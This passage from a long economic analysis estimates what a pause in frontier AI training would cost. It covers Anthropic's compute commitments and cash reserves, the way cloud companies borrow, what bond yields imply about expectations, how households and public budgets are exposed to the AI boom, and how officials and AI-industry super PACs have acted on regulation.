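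Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. It is trying to reduce the mismatch between those commitments and its revenue by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment.

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor measure of its ability to pay. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but most of this came from notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company's value rises, accountants record a larger liability for those notes, but no cash leaves the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Its ordinary business roughly broke even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue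 of $17 billion.

### Six weeks without a training run

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. According to Kahn, the prospectus shows that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year. At that rate, leaving its research chips idle for six weeks would waste roughly $2.2 billion, less than 2% of the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

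The $9.7 billion is probably too high for research computing alone. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year at $8.945 billion, so the $9.7 billion may include salaries and other research costs. Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion, or $1.5 billion for six weeks. But compute costs then rose by 77% in one quarter, to $9.9 billion. At that rate, six weeks of all Anthropic's computing, including computing for customers, would cost $4.5 billion, or 3.4% of its cash and short-term investments.

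A company that delays one training run would waste little of what it has committed to pay for, because it can use the chips for safety research, smaller experiments or paying customers. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term contracts. A short delay could save money if chips reserved for training replaced some of those rentals.

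A larger loss might come later from slower growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and the company credits its growth to new models and products. If each future model arrived six weeks late and revenue followed the same path six weeks behind, revenue growing 47% per quarter would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.8 billion on a $17 billion quarter. At 10% growth, it would be about 4% lower, or $0.7 billion. The loss would recur every quarter until the company caught up with its original path, so the total could soon exceed the cost of idle chips.

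These figures assume that new models cause all the growth. Some of it surely comes from businesses finding more uses for existing models, which a training delay wouldn't prevent. But the loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality during the third quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from 144% in the quarter before, but its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so a few months with a weaker product did not make customers leave in large numbers.

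### A pause of one year

During a year-long pause, rivals could move well ahead and much larger bills could come due. To estimate whether Anthropic could survive one, suppose it stops training new models on 1 October 2026 but keeps selling its existing ones. It pays the full $70.7 billion due that year, buys no other compute, and raises no new money.

Anthropic's other costs can be estimated from the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, it made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion, so it spent $14.5 billion. It spent $9.9 billion of that on compute and $4.6 billion on staff and everything else, the latter equivalent to about $18.5 billion a year. The total for the year of the pause is therefore $89.2 billion.

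| Revenue during the pause | Revenue, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion | Left after a year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | 67.8 | 21.4 | 110.5 |
| Falls by half | 33.9 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Stops entirely | 0 | 89.2 | 42.7 |

Anthropic could pay its bills for a year without any customers. The hypothetical developer that defaulted after a pause had far less cash. Anthropic held only about $20 billion at the end of 2025, but it has since raised far more from investors who expect AI to become hugely profitable. The expectation of abundance has therefore encouraged Anthropic to sign the contracts and also brought in the cash reserve that would let it pause.

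A company could survive a pause and still lose sales because of it. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have averaged 50% more than its third-quarter rate, a pause that kept revenue flat would cost it $33.9 billion in lost sales. A board would count those lost sales as a cost of pausing, even though they don't appear in any contract.

The years after the pause could be harder. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year. With other costs unchanged, it would need revenue of about $136 billion a year, twice its third-quarter rate. If revenue stayed flat through the pause and for two years afterwards, the company would use up $67.9 billion of its reserve in the second year and run out of money about seven months into the third. It could last longer by ending some of the arrangements that allow termination, or by selling shares. In November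 it proposed a public offering of up to $64.35 billion and a separate placement of $26 billion.

The length of a pause therefore matters less than how quickly revenue grows afterward. Anthropic might still be able to pay after a year's pause if it then released a much better model, but might be unable to after a shorter pause that permanently drove customers to a rival. A shared pause would reduce the risk of losing customers, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making most of Anthropic's proposed pacing conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same.

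OpenAI could less easily afford a pause than Anthropic. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle alone exceeds the $276.2 billion minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. In the third quarter OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A year of such losses would total nearly $44 billion, even without a pause. To pause, OpenAI would therefore need investors to keep funding its losses as well as customers to stay, and many of those investors are presumably paying for better models.

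### How some developers limit what they promise

In February 2026 Amodei said that buying even slightly too much compute could bankrupt a developer. At a conference the previous December, he had explained that a company has to order capacity years before it knows what its customers will want. It may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay for what it ordered if demand falls short. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low forecast of its own growth, near the 10th percentile, which means he expects growth to be higher about nine times in ten.

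Amodei has an interest in telling investors that he is careful, but the accounts partly support him. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments are almost twice the next year's commitments, and its shortage in the third quarter suggests that it had ordered too little capacity. But a low growth forecast presumably assumes that the company keeps training new models, so it protects Anthropic during a pause only if the pause hurts sales no more than the disappointing year the company planned for.

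Short-term compute is expensive, but a company that might want to stop can let these contracts lapse much sooner than long ones. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. If it costs 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra that quarter for flexibility it may not have wanted.

Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, partly through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment. Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The cheaper capacity should raise profits in an ordinary year, but it would also make a pause more expensive, because Anthropic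 is replacing commitments it could soon end with ones it would still have to pay during a pause.

Dina describes Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI as easier to exit than its others. They could bring Anthropic up to $84.5 billion of capacity by 2029, according to the September draft of the prospectus. Forlini reports a figure of up to $120.5 billion from the October version. Developers can evidently get some of the exit terms that Britain's Concorde treaty lacked, though probably not from every supplier or at the lowest price.

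### How the cloud companies borrow

The companies on the other side of these contracts have commitments too. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, describes how they went from relying on cash to borrowing. Hyperscalers, including Oracle, issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Most of the bonds run for more than five years, which would make a pause easier to withstand than if the companies had to repay their lenders the next year.

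Insurance against a default by these companies became more expensive in the same period, especially for those with lower credit ratings. Investors were reacting to the amount of new debt and to doubts about whether data centres would be profitable. The borrowing has since grown. The Morgan Stanley forecast that West cited for 2026 is more than $500 billion of AI-related debt. It covers more companies than the BIS figure, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't measure how much borrowing has grown.

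Hyperscalers also use separate companies to borrow for them. BIS describes a typical arrangement:

1. A group of investors sets up a company to build or buy a data centre. The hyperscaler usually owns a minority of it.
2. The new company borrows most of the money from private credit funds, insurers and other large investors.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the capacity, and it may guarantee part of the value.
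4. The new company uses the hyperscaler's rent to pay its lenders.

Most of the debt then stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the hyperscaler has committed to paying the rent that repays it. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". The rent spreads the cost of construction over several years, so the hyperscaler pays less in any one year but still owes the rent if AI growth slows.

Suppose such a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. The hyperscaler uses its right to leave before the company has repaid any debt, when the building and chips would sell for only $5 billion. The owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. The loan would be safer if the hyperscaler had guaranteed a value of $7 billion, because it would then have to pay the $2 billion difference and the lenders would lose only $1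 billion.

A pause could put pressure on these arrangements even if the hyperscalers kept paying. BIS warns that the separate companies may need to refinance loans when private lenders have become more cautious, and that banks are exposed through the credit lines they provide. The long-term bonds that hyperscalers sell directly are less vulnerable to this refinancing risk.

By late 2026, the commitments covered more capacity than the companies had received. Sean reports that Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not begun, and about $578 billion of cloud orders still to deliver at the end of September. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals roughly a fifth of those orders. Once its leases start, Amazon will owe rent whether or not Anthropic can pay. A lender to one of Amazon's landlords may therefore depend on demand for AI even if it holds no AI developer's debt.

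### Who would lose the money

If Anthropic paused training, it would lose money before its suppliers did. The suppliers would lose money only if Anthropic could no longer pay them, or if it gave up capacity they couldn't sell to other customers.

| Who | What they have at stake | When they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | The company's reserves and future profits | As soon as unused capacity or lost sales cost it money |
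| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion in minimum payments, and large investments in Anthropic | If Anthropic's value fell, or it failed to pay |
| Broadcom, a chip maker | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to it | If Anthropic stopped paying rent and nobody else wanted the chips |
| Landlords | Years of rent on buildings made for AI | If their tenant defaulted or left, and a new one paid less |
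| Lenders | Bonds and private loans | After the owners' money and any guarantees ran out |

The reserves give suppliers some reason to tolerate a pause. In the year-long example, Anthropic pays its suppliers everything due that year even if its revenue stops. They would still lose later orders and perhaps part of their investment in the company.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have mixed interests because they sell computing power to Anthropic, own part of it, compete with it and buy its models. If Anthropic lost customers to Google during a pause, Google might gain as a competitor but lose as an investor.

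Broadcom has taken a larger risk than a chip maker that only sells its products. Forlini reports that it may provide Anthropic with $42 billion of financing, compared with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Dina adds that Broadcom had sought $60 billion of debt to pay for its chips. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would be left with used chips to sell or rent, and it would still have to repay its own lenders.

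Whether suppliers could reuse the capacity depends on who else pauses. If Anthropic paused alone and gave up some of its chips, a cloud company could probably rent them to its rivals at nearly the old price. If every developer paused, they would all need fewer chips for training at the same time. A chip that had rented for $3 an hour might then bring only $2, cutting the owner's income from it by a third once the old contract ended. A shared pause may therefore be harder on the owners of chips and data centres, even though it is easier on developers.

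During a training pause, cloud companies would still deliver capacity and Anthropic would still have to pay for it. If a government instead banned new data centres, Microsoft would be unable to deliver some of the capacity it had promised, and Anthropic could cancel those parts of the contract. Microsoft and its builders would then bear more of the loss, while Anthropic would save money it had expected to spend on growth.

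The people who would lose most from a pause can't necessarily prevent one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share will give its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders could sell their shares in protest but could not outvote the founders. Suppliers and lenders can demand payment under their contracts, but as long as Anthropic has enough cash to pay them, that gives them little control over whether it trains another model.

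## How far households, public budgets and the wider economy depend on the AI boom

Anthropic's founders can pause training over the objections of outside shareholders. A government that wants every developer to pause has to consider its own budget and many more people, including pension savers who own AI shares and businesses that rely on those savers' spending.

### Why expecting to be rich raises interest rates

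Suppose a couple earns $60,000 this year and expects $100,000 next year. If they want to live equally well in both years and can borrow without interest, they will borrow $20,000 now and spend $80,000 each year. But if everyone expects to be richer and wants to borrow, nobody is left to lend, so interest rates rise until people stop trying to spend more than the economy produces.

Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

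r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ (theta) is Jones's gamma, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, the rule gives these real interest rates:

| Expected growth per year | Rate if θ is 1 | Rate if θ is 2 |
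|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this rule to examine whether financial markets expect transformative AI, defined as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. Either prospect should raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon. In their original online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

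They also checked the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on long-term government bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries gave similar results.

The rule has exceptions. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, extra money stays valuable and people still have a reason to save. The same is true if they care only about being richer than their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth can take different forms. AI could also lead people to save more as a precaution by making their future incomes more uncertain.

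### What bond markets seem to expect

In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. He called this the highest in 20 or 25 years, but nowhere near what it would be if markets shared the beliefs of many people in San Francisco (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Rates had risen by August, when the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield (annual return after inflation) of 2.973%, the highest since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

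With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a real rate of 2.91% corresponds to expected growth of 1.9% a year, an ordinary pace. But the rate is also consistent with a small chance of abundance. Suppose investors see a 90% chance that growth will be 1% a year for the next decade and a 10% chance that it will be 30%. The same assumptions then give a ten-year real rate of about 3%, only one percentage point higher than if investors were certain of 1% growth. The difference is small because extra money would be worth so little in the high-growth case that savers mostly plan for slow growth. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but not that they have ruled it out.

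Rates have in fact risen by about that much. Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the increase, and the rest is unexplained.

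*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that US government bond yields fall around AI releases too. Across 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

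Under the Ramsey rule, the fall in yields means that AI progress made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless wealth. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income and want safe bonds, or faster growth might make the government more likely to repay its debts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose instead around the release of models that anyone can download, which would make sense if investors expect such models to spread the gains more widely.

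Companies that borrow to build data centres also compete for savings, which could raise interest rates even if households expected nothing from AI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in over ten years, while governments and AI companies were selling more bonds. In early November AI shares fell amid worries about tighter rules for data centres, yet long-term yields barely moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that government deficits are the main cause of high yields, but one week is too little evidence to settle the question, and yields had fallen in October during an earlier drop in AI shares. *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026) attributes the October fall in yields to investors rushing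 into safe government bonds.

Spending by technology companies points to much higher expectations. Andrews and Farboodi note that *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers high expected growth from these companies' investment, though with great uncertainty. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) argues from the experience of the 1990s that real interest rates are still too low to be consistent with a lasting productivity boom. If the bond market reflects what most savers believe, heavy borrowing in expectation of AI abundance is confined to a few companies and their lenders.

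### Households that borrow and households that own shares

There is little evidence that households deliberately borrow against future gains from AI, and most of it is anecdotal. The columnist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that some people he knows who worry about AI safety recommend betting heavily on a rapid rise in the stock market by buying options, which cost little and pay a lot if share prices soar. These people stand to gain from fast progress but still want it to slow down.

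People who expect transformative AI might even save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over people's jobs and each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates are far lower, so few people can be behaving this way yet.

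Far more households are exposed to AI without having chosen to be. Shares made up nearly 40% of American household wealth in 2025, compared with 15% in France, according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026). The main US share index had risen by about 80% in three years. People who feel richer spend more, even if the money is in a pension fund they can't touch for decades.

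Bigot and Espic, economists at the French central bank, estimate that rising household wealth, driven largely by share prices, accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption in 2025. They used data from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how spending responds to income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and wealth, then applied the results to 2025. Wealth's contribution was close to its level just before the 2008 financial crisis.

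Consumption is nearly 70% of US output, so Bigot and Espic's estimate implies that wealth added about 0.7 percentage points to economic growth. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), puts the effect of AI on spending through share prices at only 0.1 points. The gap is partly because Bigot and Espic count all household wealth, including shares that have little to do with AI. Their figure of "half of consumption growth" is therefore not a sound measure of how much American households depend on AI.

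Some exposed households take on debt. Bigot and Espic point out that higher share prices make it easier to get credit. A family that takes out a larger mortgage because its savings have grown is relying on the AI boom, perhaps without realizing it, and will still owe the larger mortgage if share prices fall.

The economist Menzie Chinn works out what a fall in shares might do to spending in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He considers a $3 trillion fall and assumes that people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose:

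$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion

Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year, so this is a cut of about 0.4%. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year and would still grow by about 2.1%. If people cut their spending by the same 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, shares would have to lose roughly $20 trillion for this effect alone to stop consumption growing. But a crash of that size would do other damage. Banks might lend less, and people who feared losing their jobs might cut their spending by more than 2.7 cents per dollar.

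Households without AI shares may have a stronger reason to want a pause. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper mostly written by AI agents under the direction of a Federal Reserve economist, treats AI shares as insurance against losing income to AI. The insurance is incomplete because ordinary investors can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. In one example, a sudden leap in AI has a 70% chance of more than doubling a household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. A very cautious household would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to block AI, but would let AI proceed if it could fully insure itself. Chen warns that the general proof behind this result holds only if extinction is left out, and shares can't insure anyone against extinction.

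### Why AI's share of growth looks larger than it is

A country's output includes what its companies invest, but national accounts subtract imports because other countries produced them. Suppose American companies spend an extra $100 billion on data centres in a year when the economy grows by $600 billion. If $70 billion of the spending goes on imported chips and servers, only $30 billion is American output. AI investment then accounts for a twentieth of the growth, rather than the sixth it would account for if nothing were imported.

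Chinn finds that rising imports of computers and chips have offset much of the recent surge in investment. If buying less equipment and importing less of it have effects of similar size on the rest of the economy, he writes, the end of the investment boom would have little net effect on American output. He expects more harm from falling share prices.

Byron Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaii, estimates that without AI investment and the wealth from AI shares, US growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). Gains in AI shares had added $255 billion to $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022. Gangnes thinks the country would probably not be in recession without the boom, and notes that AI projects may have displaced other construction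 and investment.

Yglesias's argument is based on displacement. A reader asked him whether politicians would have to keep racing because a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias replied that people who subtract data centres from growth forget that the workers and money would go elsewhere. Electricians who no longer wire data centres can wire houses or factories, though they may take months to find that work. He suspects this subtraction persuaded the Trump administration to support the industry so strongly. If he is right, a mistaken belief about how much growth depends on AI has been enough to weaken restraint.

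### Slower growth or a recession

In November 2026 economists disagreed about how much an AI bust would hurt the economy. The research firm Capital Economics expected slower US growth but no recession, provided demand for AI services held up. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that a pullback in investment would cut growth by about 0.3 percentage points. His colleague Stephen Brown argued that data centres take so long to build that work on existing projects would continue even if companies planned fewer new ones. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports both views.

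Two weeks later, after sharp swings in share prices, the Wall Street Journal described a more worried debate. Many economists and business leaders believed that a large fall in AI investment "could cripple economic growth" even without a market crash, according to the passage in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Gangnes also thinks a sharp fall in share prices could cause a recession by cutting spending and disrupting planned investment. Chinn expects growth to stay positive if nothing else changes, but accepts that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty he can't estimate.

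Much of this disagreement is about what else would go wrong. Shearing notes that American factories made more of the equipment for the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than they do for the AI boom, and that indebted banks were more central to the housing crisis that followed. The United States looks safer now on both counts. But AI companies' bonds and leases have grown quickly, and much of the lending comes from private funds whose losses are harder to see.

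Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States, because they make the equipment. In the example above, they and other exporters would lose the $70 billion of sales that don't count towards American output. If the US government halted data-centre construction, much of the cost would therefore fall on people who can't vote in American elections.

Capital Economics also forecasts that, even without a pause, AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. If that is right, some of the economic losses attributed to a pause would have happened anyway.

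### How much governments are counting on

The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth. That would make the economy 1% larger by 2036, according to the German development bank KfW (2026). Kung and Paron write in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that, by the budget office's rules of thumb, productivity growth 0.1 points lower each year adds $388 billion to deficits over ten years. Losing all the AI growth in the forecast would therefore add very roughly $390 billion to deficits over a decade, which is 1% of the national debt of $39 trillion.

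A delay would cost less. If the gains began one year late, the economy would be 0.9% larger in 2036 instead of 1%, and the government would lose about 18% of the extra output over the decade. At the same rate, this would add about $70 billion to deficits, and a five-year delay would add about $280 billion. Even these figures are probably too high for a pause in training, because businesses would keep finding uses for existing models.

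Politicians' hopes are much larger than the official forecast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the world can only get out of its debts by growing out of them. CFR's *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examines that claim. US public debt is now about 100% of annual output. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth each year would leave it at about 124% in 2055, instead of 172%.

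Tax revenue grows with the economy, while much government spending depends on other things, such as how many people turn 65. But AI could also require new spending. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, finds that AI could completely reverse the rise in US debt only if the government didn't support workers displaced by AI, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Moody's warned in a note covered by Fortune (2026) in February that governments would face costs before they saw gains.

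Delaying AI becomes much more expensive if Congress spends the expected revenue before it arrives. Kung and Paron recall that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. Suppose Congress cuts taxes by $100 billion a year because it expects AI to raise revenue by the same amount. If a pause delays that revenue by two years, the government has to borrow $200 billion or reverse a popular tax cut.

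Some governments depend more directly on share prices. California taxes gains on shares as ordinary income, so its revenue drops when technology shares fall. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025. Losing the whole stake would barely affect the federal budget, but owning it gives officials another reason to care about demand for chips.

A pause might also change governments' borrowing costs. Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of existing US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because investors would be more confident of repayment. By that logic, news of a pause should make borrowing more expensive. Under the Ramsey rule, it should make borrowing cheaper, because slower expected growth and a lower risk of extinction would both reduce interest rates. Yields responded only slightly to November's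 worries about data-centre rules, which doesn't clearly support either prediction.

Governments that share little of AI's growth might welcome a slowdown if AI is what raises their interest rates. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that Europe may face higher rates because of AI growth elsewhere, without the growth to pay for them. For a country whose debt equals a year's output, a rate one percentage point higher eventually costs an extra 1% of output every year.

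### A crash compared with an announced slowdown

Chinn, Gangnes and Capital Economics estimate what happens if AI investment or share prices fall, but none of them models a pause in training that a government announces in advance and limits to, say, six months. During such a pause, customers could keep using AI services, and builders could finish the data centres already under way. Capital Economics expects no recession in a similar situation.

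An announcement could still set off a crash if investors took it as a sign of longer restrictions. As a rough estimate, a moderate reaction would reduce growth by slightly more than half a percentage point for a year. This adds Shearing's 0.3 points to Chinn's $81 billion, which is about a quarter of 1% of US output. The actual effect could be smaller, because people who spend less also buy fewer imports, or much larger if lenders panicked.

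The Federal Reserve could respond by cutting interest rates. But in November 2026 investors expected it to raise rates to fight inflation, which would make a sudden cut awkward. A fall in spending on data centres would reduce the pressure on prices, though, so the Federal Reserve might instead raise rates less than it had planned.

Brown lists restrictions on building data centres as a separate risk to investment. A ban on construction would stop half-finished projects at once, removing the cushion his forecast relies on. A government worried about a recession therefore has reason to prefer limits on training, with a published end date or conditions for lifting them, over a sudden halt to building.

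## What governments, lobbies and voters have done during the AI boom

If dependence on the AI boom weakens restraint, we would expect officials to argue that limits on AI would do the economy too much harm, the companies with the most at stake to lobby against limits, and limits to fail more often as the stakes grow. In the United States, officials did make that argument in 2025 and 2026. But money from the AI industry went to both sides of the debate over regulation, and voters in dozens of towns restricted data centres in the year of the heaviest investment so far.

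### Officials who cited the economy

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that AI investment accounted for about half of US economic growth. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, responded that a reversal would risk a recession and said, "We can't afford to go backwards" (Asianet Newsable, *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*, 2025).

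By May 2026 he was saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", because AI had provided 75% of first-quarter growth. Bove (2026) compares this with official data in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. Investment in computers and similar equipment, software, and research accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. That is about three-quarters, but the figure doesn't subtract the imports that offset much of this investment, and it includes plenty of software and research unrelated to AI.

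Sacks also used the argument while in office. At a meeting with legislators and technology executives, he attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". This is direct evidence that an official treated the economy's exposure to AI as a reason to oppose slowing it. It is weaker evidence that the exposure changed his mind, since he already favoured light regulation. In May he wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is", which suggests that he chose the argument partly because he expected it to persuade people.

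Presidents also like to take credit for investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists private spending commitments on AI infrastructure among Trump's achievements. A sharp fall in spending would embarrass a president who had taken credit for it, even if it barely affected the wider economy.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

Earlier in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips, which would have left taxpayers to cover losses if the borrower couldn't pay. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. Sacks ruled out a bailout, arguing that other developers would take a failed company's place. When critics read his recession warning as support for a bailout, he replied that he had "already opposed that".

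His two positions are compatible, because rivals carry on if one developer fails, while a reversal across the industry could hurt everyone who depends on the boom. By that reasoning, a pause that covers every developer threatens the economy more than one company's bankruptcy does, though it is also the kind of pause that developers can most easily withstand.

Some investors still expected a rescue in August 2026. Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* quotes a fund manager who compared AI to the interstate highways and called it too big to fail. Matt Brill of the investment company Invesco disagreed, saying "Nothing is too big to fail", but he saw the Treasury's plan to buy back long-term government bonds as a form of support because it could hold down interest rates. Lower rates also help homeowners and the Treasury itself, so the purchases don't show that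 the government was protecting the AI industry.

### Federal pressure on state laws

Congress has not regulated advanced AI, so opponents of regulation have concentrated on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, but such an order can't repeal state laws.

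In the next attempt in Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the administration proposed a measure aimed at state laws such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already repealed that ban, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

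Colorado's repeal was a success for opponents of regulation, though the repealed law was about discrimination and had little bearing on how fast AI advances. But the overall campaign against state laws achieved less than its backers wanted. In December 2026 the country still had a patchwork of state rules, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected it to remain under the new Congress.

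### Campaign money on both sides

Leading the Future, the largest political network opposing strict AI rules, wants light regulation and a single national law. It consists of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. As the claim predicts, these donors could lose a great deal if AI investment fell.

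But Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic has helped pay for campaigns in favour of regulation even though it has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, one of the largest commitments in the industry. It may expect the rules to bind its competitors as well. Supporting safeguards also costs a developer much less than supporting a long pause.

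The two networks opposed each other in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

In November it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

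*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their power in Congress from legislators' fear of them. The super PACs took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won anyway. Legislators who had avoided AI regulation for fear of similar attacks now have less reason to worry.

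AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections. The four hyperscalers planned to spend $700 billion that year, or about $80 million an hour. Investors could easily have given the super PACs far more if they had thought Congress was likely to halt that spending.

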